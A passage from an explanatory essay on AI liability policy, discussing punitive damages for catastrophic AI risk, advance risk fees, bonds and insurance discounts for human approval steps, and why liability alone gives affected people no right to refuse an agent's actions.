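If victims seldom claim, a court can in principle restore the company's incentive by awarding more to those who do. If one shop in 20 claims, and the court awards $800,000 for a $40,000 loss, the company would expect to pay $40,000 per deletion on average. This would work only if the court knew how many victims had not claimed and the company had enough money to pay.

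*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the law professor Gabriel Weil, extends this idea to disasters. Some AI accidents could be too large for any company to pay for or any insurer to cover, so Weil proposes that courts charge a company for that risk earlier, when a similar failure causes a smaller accident. Courts would do this by adding punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, even if nobody had acted maliciously or recklessly.

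Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing $10 million of damage, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected cost of the disaster is $10 million a year, but if the company has only $1 billion, it expects to pay only $100,000 of that. To charge it for the remaining $9.9 million, a court would have to add $990 million to the $10 million award whenever the smaller accident happened.

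This would make the company take the larger risk seriously, but the award would use up everything it has. If the disaster were twice as likely, the correct award would be nearly $2 billion, and the company would again be judgment-proof. The court would also have to estimate the chance of something that had never happened, and expert estimates could differ by a factor of a hundred.

American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable, and the award in this example is 99 times. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the case. A court might treat Weil's awards differently because they are meant to charge for risk.

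The proposal also depends on a smaller accident happening first. Cristian Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes instead that the government require developers to pay a fee in advance, based on risk estimates from a survey of experts, including the developers. The estimates would be just as uncertain, but a developer could lower its fee by reducing the risk before anyone was hurt.

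For ordinary agents, Weil's approach would work best where small accidents are common and resemble the serious ones. If a pharmacy's agent often cancels medicine and most patients recover, courts could increase those patients' awards to account for the risk of death. The approach would help less with a rare kind of deletion that happens without warning.

### Bonds and insurance premiums

A bond is money that a company sets aside before it acts and forfeits if it causes a specified harm or breaks a specified rule. Since 1977, US federal law has required coal companies to post one before surface mining, so that there is money to restore the land if they don't. Bonds help with companies that couldn't pay damages later, because the money is already set aside.

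A bond can also make an approval step worthwhile when the harm is hard to price. Suppose a storage company forfeits $3,000 whenever its agent deletes personal files without approval. If every such deletion is detected, the $2 step saves the company an average of $2.40 a job in forfeits, even though a court would award only $500 for the photographs. But in tests of verifiable agent insurance, structured records exposed only about 60% of broken promises in customer-service tasks. At that rate, the forfeit would have to be more than about $4,200 for the step to cover its cost.

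Bonds tie up money that a company could use for something else. If the pharmacy had to deposit $1,060,000 and its cost of capital were 8% a year, the bond would cost it about $85,000 annually. A large chain could afford that more easily than a small pharmacy with $200,000 in assets, so the requirement might drive small pharmacies out of business or keep them from using agents.

Insurance can spread that cost, provided the premium depends on the approval step. If the company were fully liable and the insurer added nothing for its own costs, the premium in the records case would be $40 a job without the step and $8 with it, so the company would build the step. Even a 25% discount on the $40 premium would save the company $10 a job. Insurers already ask about human oversight, so they could base such a discount on the answers.

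Such a discount corrects moral hazard but cannot make up for a weak claim to compensation. If a contract caps the company's liability at $2,400, the fair premium is $2.40 a job, and a 25% discount is worth 60 cents. Premiums reflect what the law makes companies pay, so lawmakers would have to raise the liability first or require the approval step directly.

### A perfect incentive still gives nobody a say

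If lawmakers solved all these problems and the company in the records case expected to pay exactly $40,000 for every wrongful deletion, it would look for the cheapest way to prevent such deletions, which might not involve asking anyone. If a second AI model could check each command for $1 and prevent as many mistakes as the $2 approval step, the company would use the model instead. The shop's records would be just as safe, but its owner would have no chance to object.

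The owner might not mind, since the records matter mainly for the income they bring, but a patient might mind very much. Someone could reasonably refuse to let an agent manage their medicine, even after hearing that it makes fewer mistakes than a pharmacist. A pharmacy that pays for every injury has a reason to make the agent safe, but no reason to accept that refusal unless patients can go elsewhere. Similarly, accurate flags would spare many families, but a parent whom an automated system has flagged as dangerous may also want to answer the accusation before officials act on it.

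Having to pay damages gives a company a reason to reduce losses, but courts do not usually award damages for being left out of a decision. If people should be able to refuse an action regardless of how much loss it would cause them, a law or contract has to give them that right directly.
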